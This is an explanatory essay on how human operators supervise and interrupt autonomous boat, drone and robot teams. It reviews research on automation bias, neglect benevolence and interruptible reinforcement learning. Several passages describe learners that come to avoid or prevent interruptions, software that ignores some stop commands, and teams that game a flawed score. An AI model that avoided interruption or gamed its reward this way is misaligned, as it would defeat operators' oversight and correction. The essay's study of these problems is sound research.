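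The fifth step is weaker, because a shortage of people is a good reason to automate a patrol even if a person would steer each boat just as well. The operator may also be better than the team at judging some of what makes behaviour correct. She knows what the commander wanted, and she doesn't need to understand a boat's tactics to see that it has entered a swimming area. Bainbridge's argument therefore applies best when the question is whether a permitted manoeuvre is good tactics, as it was in the harbour.

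Checking a result can be much easier than producing it. A hard sudoku may take an hour to fill in, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute. Similarly, an operator who could never have located the skiffs from four faint radar returns would recognise them at once on a boat's camera. If she could always check the team's results this way, she could supervise it well even if it were much better than her at finding intruders.

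An operator can't judge behaviour by its result while the team is still in the middle of its task. If she sees four boats heading east, she has to predict what they will find, which requires the radar data and some way of combining it. "Ironies of Automation" by Bainbridge describes this problem, in which a person has to check decisions that were given to a computer because it was expected to make them better. The operator can wait for the result, but if the boats have a fault, it may do damage in the meantime. The value of AlphaGo's 37th move became clear only about a hundred moves later. A Go commentator can safely wait that long, but an operator guarding a port rarely can.

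Some results are also hard to check afterwards. If no skiff appears all night, the patrol may have covered the water well or there may have been no skiffs. If the boats find two, the operator knows the manoeuvre achieved something, but not whether a third skiff got past while the boats were gathered in the east.

During a task, an operator can check conditions that should hold throughout. She can compare a boat's reported position with the harbour radar, look at its fuel and confirm that it is outside the prohibited areas. If the positions agree, a navigation fault is much less likely. These checks would have ruled out the explanation on which the harbour operator acted, though they would not have proved that going east was a good idea.

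Bainbridge recommends that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and criteria she can understand, and work at a speed she can follow, even if this is not the most efficient approach. Otherwise, when she disagrees with a decision, she cannot trace it back to the step where her reasoning and the computer's differ. For an adaptive team, this could reduce the performance gains that learning was meant to provide.

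Even when operators can check a computer's decisions, doing so adds to their work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aid than without it, because the operators made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer. She also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She connects this with the operators' need to keep their skills and status, so operators sometimes interrupt a system without suspecting a fault.

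### Complacency and automation bias

An operator can also interrupt too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes some paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. It contrasts them with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, where an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene because nothing about the ship's behaviour seemed strange enough to act on. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

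Complacency and automation bias affect the decision at different points. A complacent operator stops looking properly, so she has less evidence and her sensitivity falls. An operator with automation bias may look at the evidence but give too much weight to the system's reports. For example, she may accept the boats' report that their navigation is normal even though the harbour radar shows one of them half a mile out of position.

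Limited human attention is part of the problem. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source on which very little happens. Plants therefore use automatic alarms, but someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

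Good automation can also hide its own failures. Bainbridge describes controllers that correct for a developing fault, so that nothing looks wrong until the fault is beyond control. The same could happen in an adaptive team. If one boat's radar weakened and its neighbours widened their lanes to compensate, the operator's map would still show full coverage. She might learn about the weak radar only when a second boat failed and the others could no longer fill the gap. She would have seen unusual lanes throughout, but could easily have taken them for another useful adaptation.

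Lange and colleagues warned of this danger in their 2012 chapter, and the worked example gives an idea of how much harm it could do. Suppose that after a briefing on the team's strange but successful tactics, the operator stops 15% of correct episodes instead of 30%. If her sensitivity stays the same, she will now stop 63% of faults instead of 80%. Her mistaken interruptions fall from 285 to about 143, and her missed faults rise from 10 to about 18.5. The briefing reduces the total harm if a missed fault is less than about 17 times as harmful as a mistaken interruption, and increases it otherwise.

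If 95% of unfamiliar episodes are correct, an operator who knows this has a more accurate picture of the team than one who assumes the worst, so this higher threshold is not in itself complacency. But she may also stop comparing positions and checking fuel, because she already has an explanation for anything the boats might do. Her sensitivity would then fall too, and she would miss even more faults than these figures imply. The chapter reports no experiment on how often this happens, and the half-hour limit on attention suggests that it could happen without any briefing.

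## What an interruption does to the team

The rule for when to interrupt takes the harm from a mistaken interruption as a given number, but that harm depends on what the interruption does to the team. When the harbour operator recalled the four boats, she changed where they were going and broke up an arrangement that involved the other two. If the boats were still learning, the recall could also have changed how they behaved on later patrols. A justified interruption can have the same three effects, so an operator who is right about a fault still has to think about how and when to step in.

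### Waiting before the next command

Much research on supervising several robots assumes that a robot does worse the longer its operator ignores it. Neglect tolerance is how long an operator can leave a robot alone before its performance drops. If a boat can patrol for nine minutes without help and then needs one minute of attention, one operator could in theory look after ten boats by visiting each in turn. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) calls this number the fan-out and describes it as an upper bound for robots that work independently. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) pairs neglect tolerance with interaction efficiency, which describes how a robot's performance rises once a person attends to it again.

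A team of robots that coordinate with one another sometimes does better if the operator waits before giving the next command, a property called neglect benevolence. The same team can also do worse if the operator waits too long. For example, it may need a minute to settle after a command and still need help after ten minutes.

*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) introduced the concept of neglect benevolence and looked for it in an experiment. Twenty-one people each guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre area to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm could pass over targets without finding them. The operator could stop the robots, give them a heading, or switch on spacing rules that pushed close neighbours apart and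 pulled distant ones together.

A heading command worked as follows:

1. Each robot received the heading but misjudged it, because its own sense of direction was off.
2. Every two seconds, each robot changed its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours' headings.
3. The errors partly cancelled out, and robots in contact with one another ended up moving the same way.
4. A new heading command brought the errors back, and the averaging had to start again.

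An operator who gave commands in quick succession therefore kept the swarm in its most disorderly phase.

Everyone completed the task under three conditions. The first had no delay. In the second, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the picture took another 10 seconds to come back, so people waited 20 seconds to see the effect of an order. The third had the same delay, but a predictive display used each robot's speed and heading to show where it would be when a new order took effect on the screen.

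| Average per person | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Commands issued | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity is a graph theory measure that is zero when the swarm has split into separate groups and rises as robots have more neighbours in range. It was higher in both delayed conditions. People who had to wait to see the effect of a heading command usually waited before sending the next one, which gave the robots more time to agree on a direction.

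Walker and colleagues take this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. The result is good evidence that frequent commands break up a swarm, but weaker evidence that waiting improves the mission, because people with the delay also found fewer targets. A better-connected swarm did not make up for having to wait 20 seconds to see the effect of each command. The study had no condition in which people saw the swarm live but had to wait between commands.

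The predictive display comes closest to one. With it, people gave about a third fewer commands than they did without any delay, and found one fewer target on average. That difference was not statistically significant, though a study of 21 people could easily miss a small effect.

People held back some kinds of command, but they often switched on the spacing rules before they could have seen the effect of the last heading. Those who used the rules after most headings kept the swarm together and covered more ground, but it strayed further from the direction they wanted. Those who rarely used them got the opposite result, and both groups found about the same number of targets. How long to wait therefore depends on whether the mission needs accurate movement or a tight group. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication* suggests that software could use three measures to estimate whether a swarm still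 needs time: how long ago the operator last intervened, how accurately the robots are holding their direction and how well they are keeping together.

### When waiting is faster

Waiting can also help a team reach a new goal sooner, and a single number is enough to show why. Suppose a team's position is a coordinate that starts at 10, and each second it closes the distance to its goal at a rate of 0.1. Its position after t seconds is

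position = goal + (start − goal) × e^(−0.1t)

The team is heading for 0 when the commander decides that it should go to 5 instead. If the operator sends the order at once, the team slows down as it approaches 5 and takes 39.1 seconds to come within 0.1 of it. If she waits, the team is still moving fast towards 0 when it passes 5, so it comes within 0.1 of 5 after 6.7 seconds. She can redirect it then.

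| Operator sends the order after | Team is within 0.1 of the new goal, to stay, after |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 39.1 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 34.8 seconds |
| 6.7 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| 8 seconds | 24.2 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 35.8 seconds |
| 12 seconds | 41.9 seconds |

Delaying the new order helps only if four conditions hold. The old route must pass near the new goal. If the new goal were 15, the team would be moving away from it, and waiting 6.7 seconds would delay its arrival from 39.1 seconds to 52.7. The team must also slow down near its goal, because a team that always moved at the same speed would reach 5 just as soon with an immediate order as with a delayed one. The operator must know roughly when to act, since an order after more than about 11 seconds is worse than an immediate one. Finally, staying on the old route must not cause harm in the meantime.

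Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined the idea in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*. A system exhibits neglect benevolence if, for a given set of rules of motion, measure of performance (such as time to the goal), new goal and human command, there are states in which giving the command immediately makes performance worse than giving it later. They proved that this happens in a class of linear systems and showed how to calculate the best moment for the command. Sycara, one of the paper's four authors, describes the class as all stable linear time-invariant systems. In these systems, the rate of change depends linearly on the current state and the input, the rules stay the same over time, and the system settles down if left alone. The coordinate in the example is a system of this kind.

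The theorem proves that such states exist, not that operators should usually wait. It also may not apply to an adaptive team, because it assumes that the team's behaviour is linear and time-invariant. Boats that change course when three radar returns agree break the first assumption, and boats that keep learning break the second. Waiting may still help these teams, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

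Sycara gives an example in which an operator sent a command to change formation at 10.0 seconds, which was too early. The best moment was 20.6 seconds. In another example, the operator redirected a swarm as soon as the goal changed, and the swarm split, so only four robots arrived. All of them arrived when the command came later. She adds that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the command is late. In the coordinate example, the team can reach 5 within 15 seconds only if the operator sends the order within a window of about one second, near the seventh second.

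People can learn this kind of timing. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, asked people to switch a swarm from one formation to another and compared their timing with the calculated optimum. Participants learned to come close to the optimum, and did better with displays that showed the quantities the robots had to agree on. The task had a known goal and no faults, so participants had to decide when to act but not whether the swarm was working properly.

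When an operator suspects a fault, waiting gives a healthy team time to settle and gives her more evidence, but it also gives a faulty team more time to do damage. In the harbour case, another minute might have brought one of the boats close enough to film the skiffs. But if a bad compass had been taking the boats towards rocks, she could have lost one in that minute.

A doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University showed that changing when some members of a swarm updated their shared estimate was enough to change what the whole swarm agreed on. An operator who pauses a few vehicles could therefore change where the others go.

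The effect of a command also depends on its strength. *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) describes a simulated swarm modelled on honeybees choosing a nest site. The operator could place a beacon to attract robots to a location. A weak beacon attracted only robots that were already exploring nearby, while a strong one also sent robots out from the hub and made them ignore sites elsewhere.

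The researchers then simulated an operator who kept calling robots to an excellent site without knowing that traps surrounded it. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots with the weak beacon and at least 80% with the strong one. The strong beacon also let an operator with false information push the swarm into choosing a poor site. The simulated operator was unusually stubborn, ignoring everything the swarm reported, so the figures are a poor guide to how often people would cause such losses. They do show how much a swarm's own behaviour can limit the damage from a bad command if the command leaves it some freedom.

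### Stopping one vehicle in a shared plan

A vehicle's part in a team plan often depends on what the other vehicles are doing. Suppose the harbour operator takes manual control of two of the four boats in the east, and they stop sharing radar returns with the team. Under the rules described earlier, a boat leaves its lane only if its return agrees with returns from at least two other boats. Each remaining boat's return can now match only one other, so those two boats go back to their lanes. Taking over two boats has therefore stopped all four, and when the operator sees the other two turn back by themselves, she may take it as a sign that the trip was a fault.

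*A Mechanism for Smoothly Handling Human Interrupts in Team Oriented Plans* (Farinelli, Marchi and colleagues, 2015) addresses interruptions in teams of robotic boats that measure water quality. One or a few operators manage between five and 25 boats. An operator sometimes has to take a boat out of the plan for reasons the team cannot sense, such as an approaching ship. Before this work, the operator usually had to restart the whole plan after doing so.

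Their plans are coloured Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between the stages of a plan. Each token marks a boat's current stage, and its "colour" identifies the boat. An event moves tokens to the next stage only when all the tokens it requires are present. If the next stage requires three boats at a meeting point and the operator has sent one away, the other two may wait there indefinitely.

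Farinelli and colleagues add a branch to the diagram wherever an interruption might occur:

1. The operator triggers an interruption, either for selected boats or for the whole team.
2. The tokens of those boats move to a separate recovery plan, such as driving to a charging station.
3. The interrupted boats cannot advance in the main plan during the recovery. The other boats carry on if their work does not depend on them.
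4. When the recovery ends, the tokens return to a stage that the designer chose in advance. In the test plan, the boats then resume their routes with the same locations still assigned to them.

The designer can decide how the plan responds to an interruption based on the interrupted boat's role. If two boats have to work closely together and the operator interrupts one, the plan can put the other in a holding pattern. If the interrupted boat's role is minor, the others can continue without it.

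The researchers compared this method with aborting the plan, dealing with the event and starting again. In simulated missions where boats had to leave to have their batteries replaced, the new method reduced mission time by 6% to 48% and the operator's clicks by 64% to 80%. In missions where a danger forced every boat to stop, it reduced clicks but did not significantly change mission time, because all the boats had to wait under either method.

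The largest time savings are partly due to a weak comparison method, which left every boat idle while one had its battery replaced. The researchers note that the operator could have given the other boats a new plan meanwhile, but this would have taken many more clicks. The simulated operator also always interrupted the right boats at the right time, so the study measured how well a team recovers from a correct interruption.

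The same mechanism would make a mistaken interruption less harmful, which is also a reason to interrupt more readily. In the earlier case, where a missed fault was nine times as harmful as a mistaken interruption, halving the harm of a mistaken interruption would lower the operator's threshold for interrupting from 10% to about 5%. Some of the benefit would then come from catching more faults, and mistaken interruptions may become more frequent.

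A learned team is harder to prepare in this way because its neural network has no labelled stages, so a designer cannot mark where an interrupted boat should rejoin. The designer could instead remove and return boats at random during training, so the team practises recovering. The team would then be well prepared only for the kinds of interruption included in training.

### How interruptions change what a learner prefers

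A team that keeps learning can also carry the effects of an interruption into later missions. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and gradually learns to choose those that have led to more reward. An operator who stops an action often stops the reward as well, so the software may learn that the action is not worthwhile.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or carry boxes in from outside. Sorting earns a reward of 0.6, and carrying earns 1 because it is more important. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person shuts it down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying now earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort. The person wanted to keep it out of the rain, but the shutdowns taught it to avoid the more important job even in dry weather.

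An operator who always recalled boats from the eastern edge could have the same effect without meaning to. The boats would never earn the reward for finding a skiff there, so they would learn to treat leaving their lanes as wasted time. After enough recalls they would stay in their lanes, and she might believe the fault had gone away.

A learner may also find ways to prevent interruptions. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Both earn rewards for arriving quickly and lose a little for following too closely. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to do so when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car is never interrupted itself, but it learns from the interruptions of Adam's car to follow closely.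 When there is snow on the road and Adam needs to brake, he can't do it safely.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong wanted software that obeys an interruption without learning to avoid or seek it. They describe an interruption by a rule for when it starts, the policy the software must follow while it lasts, and the probability θ that the software complies once somebody presses the interrupt button. The software is safely interruptible if θ can rise towards 1 over time while its learned policy still approaches the best policy for a world with no further interruptions.

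Some common learning methods already have this property. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each situation and updates it after every step:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best next estimate)

Here α sets how fast the software learns and γ sets how much future reward counts. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the estimate for the action that comes next instead of the estimate for the best one available.

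Suppose the estimate for staying in a lane is 4. Leaving earns nothing immediately, but the boat can then continue east (estimate 10) or turn back (estimate 2). With γ at 0.9, Q-learning moves its estimate for leaving towards 0.9 × 10 = 9, even if the operator forces the boat to turn back. Sarsa uses the forced action, so it moves its estimate towards 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The next time, a boat using Q-learning would still leave its lane, while one using Sarsa would stay. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by calculating its update with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

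Q-learning can give the right answer only if the boat has sometimes continued east and learned the value of doing so, which it couldn't do if an operator stopped every attempt. The proof therefore lets the software ignore some interruptions, but less often over time. Under one of the paper's schedules, the chance of ignoring a stop could be as high as 14% after 1,000 steps and would still be 7% after a million.

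Few commanders would accept that from an armed boat. El Mhamdi and colleagues, who use similar schedules, explain that these schedules cover the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt every vehicle at every step, and that compliance could rise faster in practice. The boats would gain the missing experience if the operator let some of the unfamiliar manoeuvres continue. They could also gain it in a simulator before they go to sea.

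The guarantee has two other limits. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has chosen a correct reward. If the score rewards boats for losing skiffs and finding them again, a safely interruptible team will go back to weaving as soon as the operator stops intervening, because it has not learned from her interruptions. They also point out that a learner should not ignore every interruption. One that is shut down at two o'clock every night, for example, should plan its work so that the shutdown does little harm.

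### Why a team needs more than safe individuals

The definition for a single learner depends on a best policy, and in a team the best policy for one vehicle depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore proposed dynamic safe interruptibility, which concerns how the vehicles learn and not where they end up. It has two conditions:

- The vehicles must keep trying every combination of actions in every situation, even as the probability of complying with an interruption rises towards 1.
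- Given the current situation, the action taken and the vehicles' current estimates, the next update must not depend on how likely interruptions are.

Suitable methods, including Q-learning, meet both conditions if every vehicle observes what all the others did and learns the value of each combination of actions. This soon becomes impractical, because six boats with five possible actions each have 15,625 combinations in every situation. Many teams therefore use independent learners, which learn only the value of their own actions and treat the other vehicles as part of the surroundings.

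Independent learners fail the second condition, which El Mhamdi and colleagues prove with a small game. Vehicles A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a point if they choose the same number. B currently chooses 1 unless it is exploring, when it picks either number with equal chance. Interruptions force A to choose 0 and B to choose 1. If B explores on 20% of its turns, A's choice of 0 earns a point 10% of the time without interruptions. If B is interrupted on 90% of its turns, that falls to 1%. A cannot tell that interruptions are the reason 0 earns points less often, so it lowers its estimate of the value of choosing 0.

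Something similar could happen in the harbour. Suppose two boats must go east together to confirm a faint return, but the operator keeps recalling one of them. The other finds nothing on its own and learns that leaving its lane is pointless, although the operator has never recalled it. Making each boat safely interruptible individually would not prevent this.

El Mhamdi and colleagues solve the problem by pruning. After each step, every vehicle receives a signal that shows whether an operator interrupted any of them. If so, they all leave that step out of their learning. In the small game, A would learn only from turns when B was free to choose, and its estimate for 0 would no longer depend on how often the operator interfered.

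Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting interrupted experience is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Both claims can be right, because the effect of deletion depends on what triggers an interruption. In the model that El Mhamdi and colleagues use, interruptions depend on the situation before the vehicles act, not on how the action turns out, so deleting the interrupted steps leaves a fair sample of outcomes.

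Real operators often wait to see how a manoeuvre develops before deciding whether to interrupt. Suppose the boats try a manoeuvre ten times. Five attempts would succeed and earn 10 points each, and five would fail and earn nothing, so the true average is 5. If the operator foresees four of the failures and stops them, pruning the interrupted attempts leaves five successes and one failure, for an average of 8.3. The team will then overrate the manoeuvre because the operator caught most of its failures.

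Pruning also throws away a lot of experience. If an operator interrupts each of six boats independently on 10% of steps, the team discards about 47% of all steps. The proofs assume that the software stores its estimates in a table and has full information about the situation at every step. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work, and warn that a network may adapt too closely to the situations that interruptions push it into.

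### When interruptions become lessons

Other training methods use interventions deliberately. If the operator takes over a boat and steers it back to its lane, the software can record what she did and learn to imitate it in similar situations. If she only presses stop, the software can treat that as a penalty for whatever the boat was doing. Both approaches can correct a flawed score. If boats lose skiffs on purpose and the operator keeps stopping them, her interventions provide information that the score lacks, and a team that learned from them would stop losing skiffs on purpose.

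These methods assume that the operator is usually right, so a mistaken interruption teaches the team to drop correct behaviour. In the earlier worked example, 88% of the operator's interruptions were mistaken, but she could still be worth having because missed faults can do so much harm. If the software learned from her, it would treat each precautionary interruption as a judgement that the behaviour was bad, and 88% of those judgements would be wrong.

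The problem may get worse as the team improves. In the robot-arm study described earlier, about 23% of the corrections people gave the competent robot were mistaken, compared with less than 1% for the incompetent one. A method that works well early in training, when most interruptions are justified, could therefore start to remove good behaviour once the team is skilled.

Such mistakes are hard to notice because a team that has learned to stay in its lanes surprises its operator less, so she interrupts it less, and both changes look like progress. But the team may also have lost the tactics that made learning worthwhile. If operators had trained the learned patrol described earlier to move like the scripted one, it might have lost its advantage against threats from two sides.

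Even without aircraft that learn in flight, the Air Force could run into this problem if it achieves the overnight software corrections Lieutenant Colonel Jensen hopes for. If a pilot dislikes a manoeuvre because he misunderstood it, engineers might remove it from every aircraft by the next morning. They could reduce that risk by first checking the recorded sensor data and replaying the situation in a simulator to see what would have happened if the pilot had let the aircraft continue.

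## Whether operators' interventions help or harm in practice

When an operator stops a manoeuvre, nobody sees how it would have ended. The skiffs got through after the harbour operator recalled four boats, but that doesn't prove she was wrong, because they might have got through anyway. A log of her orders would not settle the question either, because it would not show what the boats would have done without her.

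Researchers have two main ways to estimate what would have happened if the operator had not intervened. They can run the same mission twice, once with an operator who can intervene and once without, or they can record everything up to the moment the operator takes over and simulate the rest of the mission without the takeover.

Matched runs use real vehicles for both outcomes, but the runs soon diverge. If a robot turns left in one run and right in the other, the two missions may have little in common ten minutes later. Matched runs can therefore show whether having an operator helped overall, but not whether a particular interruption did. A simulation can address a single interruption because both versions share the same history up to the takeover. Everything after that point comes from a model, so the result depends on the model's accuracy.

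### Simulating what happens after a takeover

Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, has used the second method on a large scale. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, analysed 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019. A trained operator sat behind the wheel and could take over at any time. For each takeover, the method worked as follows:

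1. The researchers gave a simulator the car's position and movement just before the takeover, along with its recorded sensor data. The driving software that had been on the car that day then carried on driving.
2. They checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded path of another road user.
3. If it did, they replaced the recorded path with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved.
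4. If the two still touched, they estimated how serious the collision would have been from the speed and angle of impact.

The third step prevents false collisions in the simulation. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross, but the operator takes over and keeps going, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If the simulator let the car slow down but replayed that driver's recorded path, he would hit the back of the car, although in reality he would probably have braked too.

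According to the simulations, 27 takeovers prevented a contact. In two more cases, the car was in a collision despite the takeover, but the collision would have been moderately worse without it. In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulated car touched nothing.

Operators made only a tiny fraction of their takeovers for safety reasons, so the 99.9% figure is not a false-alarm rate. Measuring how often operators were mistaken would require looking only at takeovers in which they feared a collision. Even then, the lack of a collision would not show that the operator was mistaken, because a car can behave wrongly without hitting anything, for example by blocking a junction.

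Schwall and colleagues describe the simulations as "informative, but not definitive". Their model of other road users gives a single response to each situation, while real drivers vary, and a slightly slower reaction can turn a near miss into a crash. One takeover happened late at night, when a car came the wrong way down the road. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked to a complete stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The researchers had assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not swerve. If they had assumed an alert driver, the takeover might have looked unnecessary.

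A harbour patrol would be much harder to simulate than a Waymo takeover. Waymo's simulations cover a few seconds after each takeover, whereas four boats might need ten minutes to reach the eastern edge and identify what was there. The simulator would also need to predict how the skiffs' crews would behave, since they might change course when they saw the boats coming. Waymo could base its models on records of real collisions and near misses, but a navy is unlikely to have many recordings of skiff crews reacting to its boats.

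### Twelve search missions with and without an operator

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran matched search and rescue missions with real robots. The robots came from a team that had tied for the top score in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which robots searched tunnels and caves for hidden objects.

Four of the study's sixteen missions were earlier cave runs that the researchers analysed afterwards. The researchers credit the operators' directions in those runs with two extra finds, but without a comparison run, nobody can tell whether the robots would have reached the same objects later by themselves. The other twelve missions were a controlled experiment designed to answer that kind of question.

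Each of the twelve runs lasted 30 minutes on an outdoor course in Brisbane with 16 hidden objects, such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor. Three or four ground robots, some on tracks and some on legs, divided the exploration among themselves. The two expert operators each had experience of about 100 runs. An operator first ran a course with full control of the robots, then ran the same course again when he could only confirm the objects they reported. Safety staff on the course could still stop a robot that was about to cause damage.

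Even with full control, the operators drove a robot directly for only about two minutes per mission on average. Most of the time they let the robots drive themselves and influenced where the robots went, for example by marking an area to explore first. The experiment therefore tested redirection much more than emergency stops.

| Course | Missions | Objects found with operator control | Objects found without it |
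|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |
| **Total** | | **90** | **79** |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81. The difference comes from mission 8, in which the operator confirmed two more objects after the 30 minutes were over. The researchers write that these did not score, but their total is correct only if they did. A robot had detected one of the two, a rope, with 31 seconds left, but the operator missed the deadline by not looking at the report until 43 seconds after the end.

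Seven of the 11 missing objects come from missions 5 and 6. An obstacle on that course had created a narrow gap, and without an operator the robots failed to explore the area beyond it. One robot got through but went no further. The operator, who could only watch, thought it would have been enough to drive the robot a little past a chair or give it a couple of waypoints. This is good evidence that a small intervention can save a mission when robots are stuck.

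The comparison is weaker evidence about how much operators help on average. Without operator control, the robots found 7 objects in mission 6 and 14 on the same course in missions 7 and 8. Two unassisted runs of the same course could therefore differ by as much as the largest gap between an assisted run and its unassisted partner. Without missions 5 and 6, the totals are 76 objects with operator control and 72 without. Operators were ahead in three of the six pairs and level in the other three. If operator control made no difference, all three uneven pairs would still favour the same side one time in four.

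The assisted run also always came first. By the second run the operator had already seen pictures of much of the course, which could have helped him confirm objects faster and made the unassisted robots look better. Wear on the robots could have made them look worse, although the staff checked them before every run. If half the pairs had started with the unassisted run, the researchers could have separated these effects from that of the operator's assistance.

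Directing the robots also seems to have slowed the operators. With full control, they took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not intervene. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds.

In mission 1, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator did not look at the report for another ten minutes and submitted it nearly 14 minutes into the run. In mission 2, the robots detected the mannequin more than three and a half minutes later than in mission 1, but the operator submitted the report about six minutes earlier. Knowing the course may explain some of the difference, and nobody had told the operators to submit reports as fast as possible. But in a real rescue, a delay like the one in mission 1 could matter more than finding one extra rope.

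The team needed two emergency stops in total with an operator in control and three without, which is too few to show a difference.

### What the operators said afterwards

In an interview after watching mission 8, an expert operator with about 100 runs of experience said, "I think I predicted incorrectly." He had expected the robots' routes to leave them too little time to cover the course, but they covered it quickly. They found all 16 objects, counting two found late, whereas he had found 14 on the same course with full control. Despite his experience, he had mistaken a sound plan for a poor one, and if he had been in control, he might have redirected the robots.

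Operators also foresaw problems that the robots missed. In mission 2, an operator watched a legged robot walk into a grassy area and said he would have moved it away, which might have prevented a fall. He added that he wasn't sure whether his interventions would have helped overall.

The clearest report of harm comes from a cave run outside the twelve missions. The operators lost confidence in the robots' software and took over manually, but they made the robots roll over, which damaged the hardware. An operator may be worse than the software at controlling a robot on rough ground, especially through a camera.

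One operator said that trouble with the robots had put him in a worse mood before mission 5 and that he felt more inclined to intervene, though he thought the harder course might also have been the reason. Of the assisted runs, mission 5 had the largest advantage over its paired run. An operator can therefore intervene more often for a poor reason and still do well if the robots happen to need help.

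After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they trusted them more and would intervene less in future. One concluded that he should "just leave them be" unless he had a clear reason to step in. The paper does not test whether the operators acted on these intentions. If they did, the later assisted runs involved less intervention than the early ones, and the 90 objects come from runs with two different styles of supervision.

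Intervening less would probably have done little harm on these courses. The same operators said that a robot in trouble is usually easy to recognise, because it stops making progress or heads into a gap that is too narrow. An operator who waited for these signs could still have rescued the robots in mission 6. The harbour operator has no such sign to wait for, because a boat with a navigation fault keeps moving, just as a boat following a skiff does.

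### Stepping in early in simulated tunnels

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people each watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. The robot's software and the operator's display came from the same Subterranean Challenge team. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a waypoint. The robot's movements were a recording, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened, when the display stopped. The researchers later simulated what the robot would have done with that waypoint and compared the area it explored with the area it covered when nobody intervened.

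| Group | People | When they stepped in | Area covered, compared with the robot alone | Average confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 11 | Earliest | No significant difference | 7.0 |
| Intermediate | 11 | Later | More | 4.2 |
| Experienced | 5 | Later | More | 6.8 |

Among the 19 people who gave a confidence rating, novices were about as confident as experienced users. However, novices' interventions did not significantly improve on leaving the robot alone, and some reduced the area it covered. A commander therefore could not have used confidence to decide whose interventions to trust.

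Novices also gave poorer directions, so stepping in early may not be the reason they did worse. In the first tunnel, for example, novices and intermediate users sent the robot into a narrow passage that it could not easily handle, while experienced users pointed it away from the trouble. The one-intervention limit also put early interveners at a disadvantage. Unlike a real operator, someone who stepped in before the robot got stuck could not help again if it got stuck later.

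The designers had also built a failure into every tunnel, so doing nothing was never the right choice. The study could therefore measure how early people intervened, but not how often they stopped a robot that would have succeeded. Measuring that would have required tunnels in which the robot hesitated, looked stuck and then recovered. One experienced participant suspected that the second tunnel was partly like this, and said that with more patience he might have seen the robot return to the most efficient task by itself.

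The third tunnel comes closest to a test of mistaken interruptions, because for most of the run anyone who intervened was redirecting a robot that was working well. The robot explored more of this tunnel by itself than it did after people intervened. Its first serious difficulty came near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short unexplored one.

Only a few participants noticed the wrong turn and corrected it. The robot was still moving normally, so it gave none of the obvious signs that novices relied on. To see the mistake, participants had to compare the route with the map and think about what remained to explore. People can therefore interrupt a robot that is working well and overlook a real error in the same mission.

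### Why guidance helped and rapid replanning did not

Two papers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) report results from the same experiment but seem to disagree about whether operators improve a team of unmanned vehicles. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues) reports that human guidance improved performance by up to 50%. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) reports that rapid replanning can overload operators and make the whole system perform worse.

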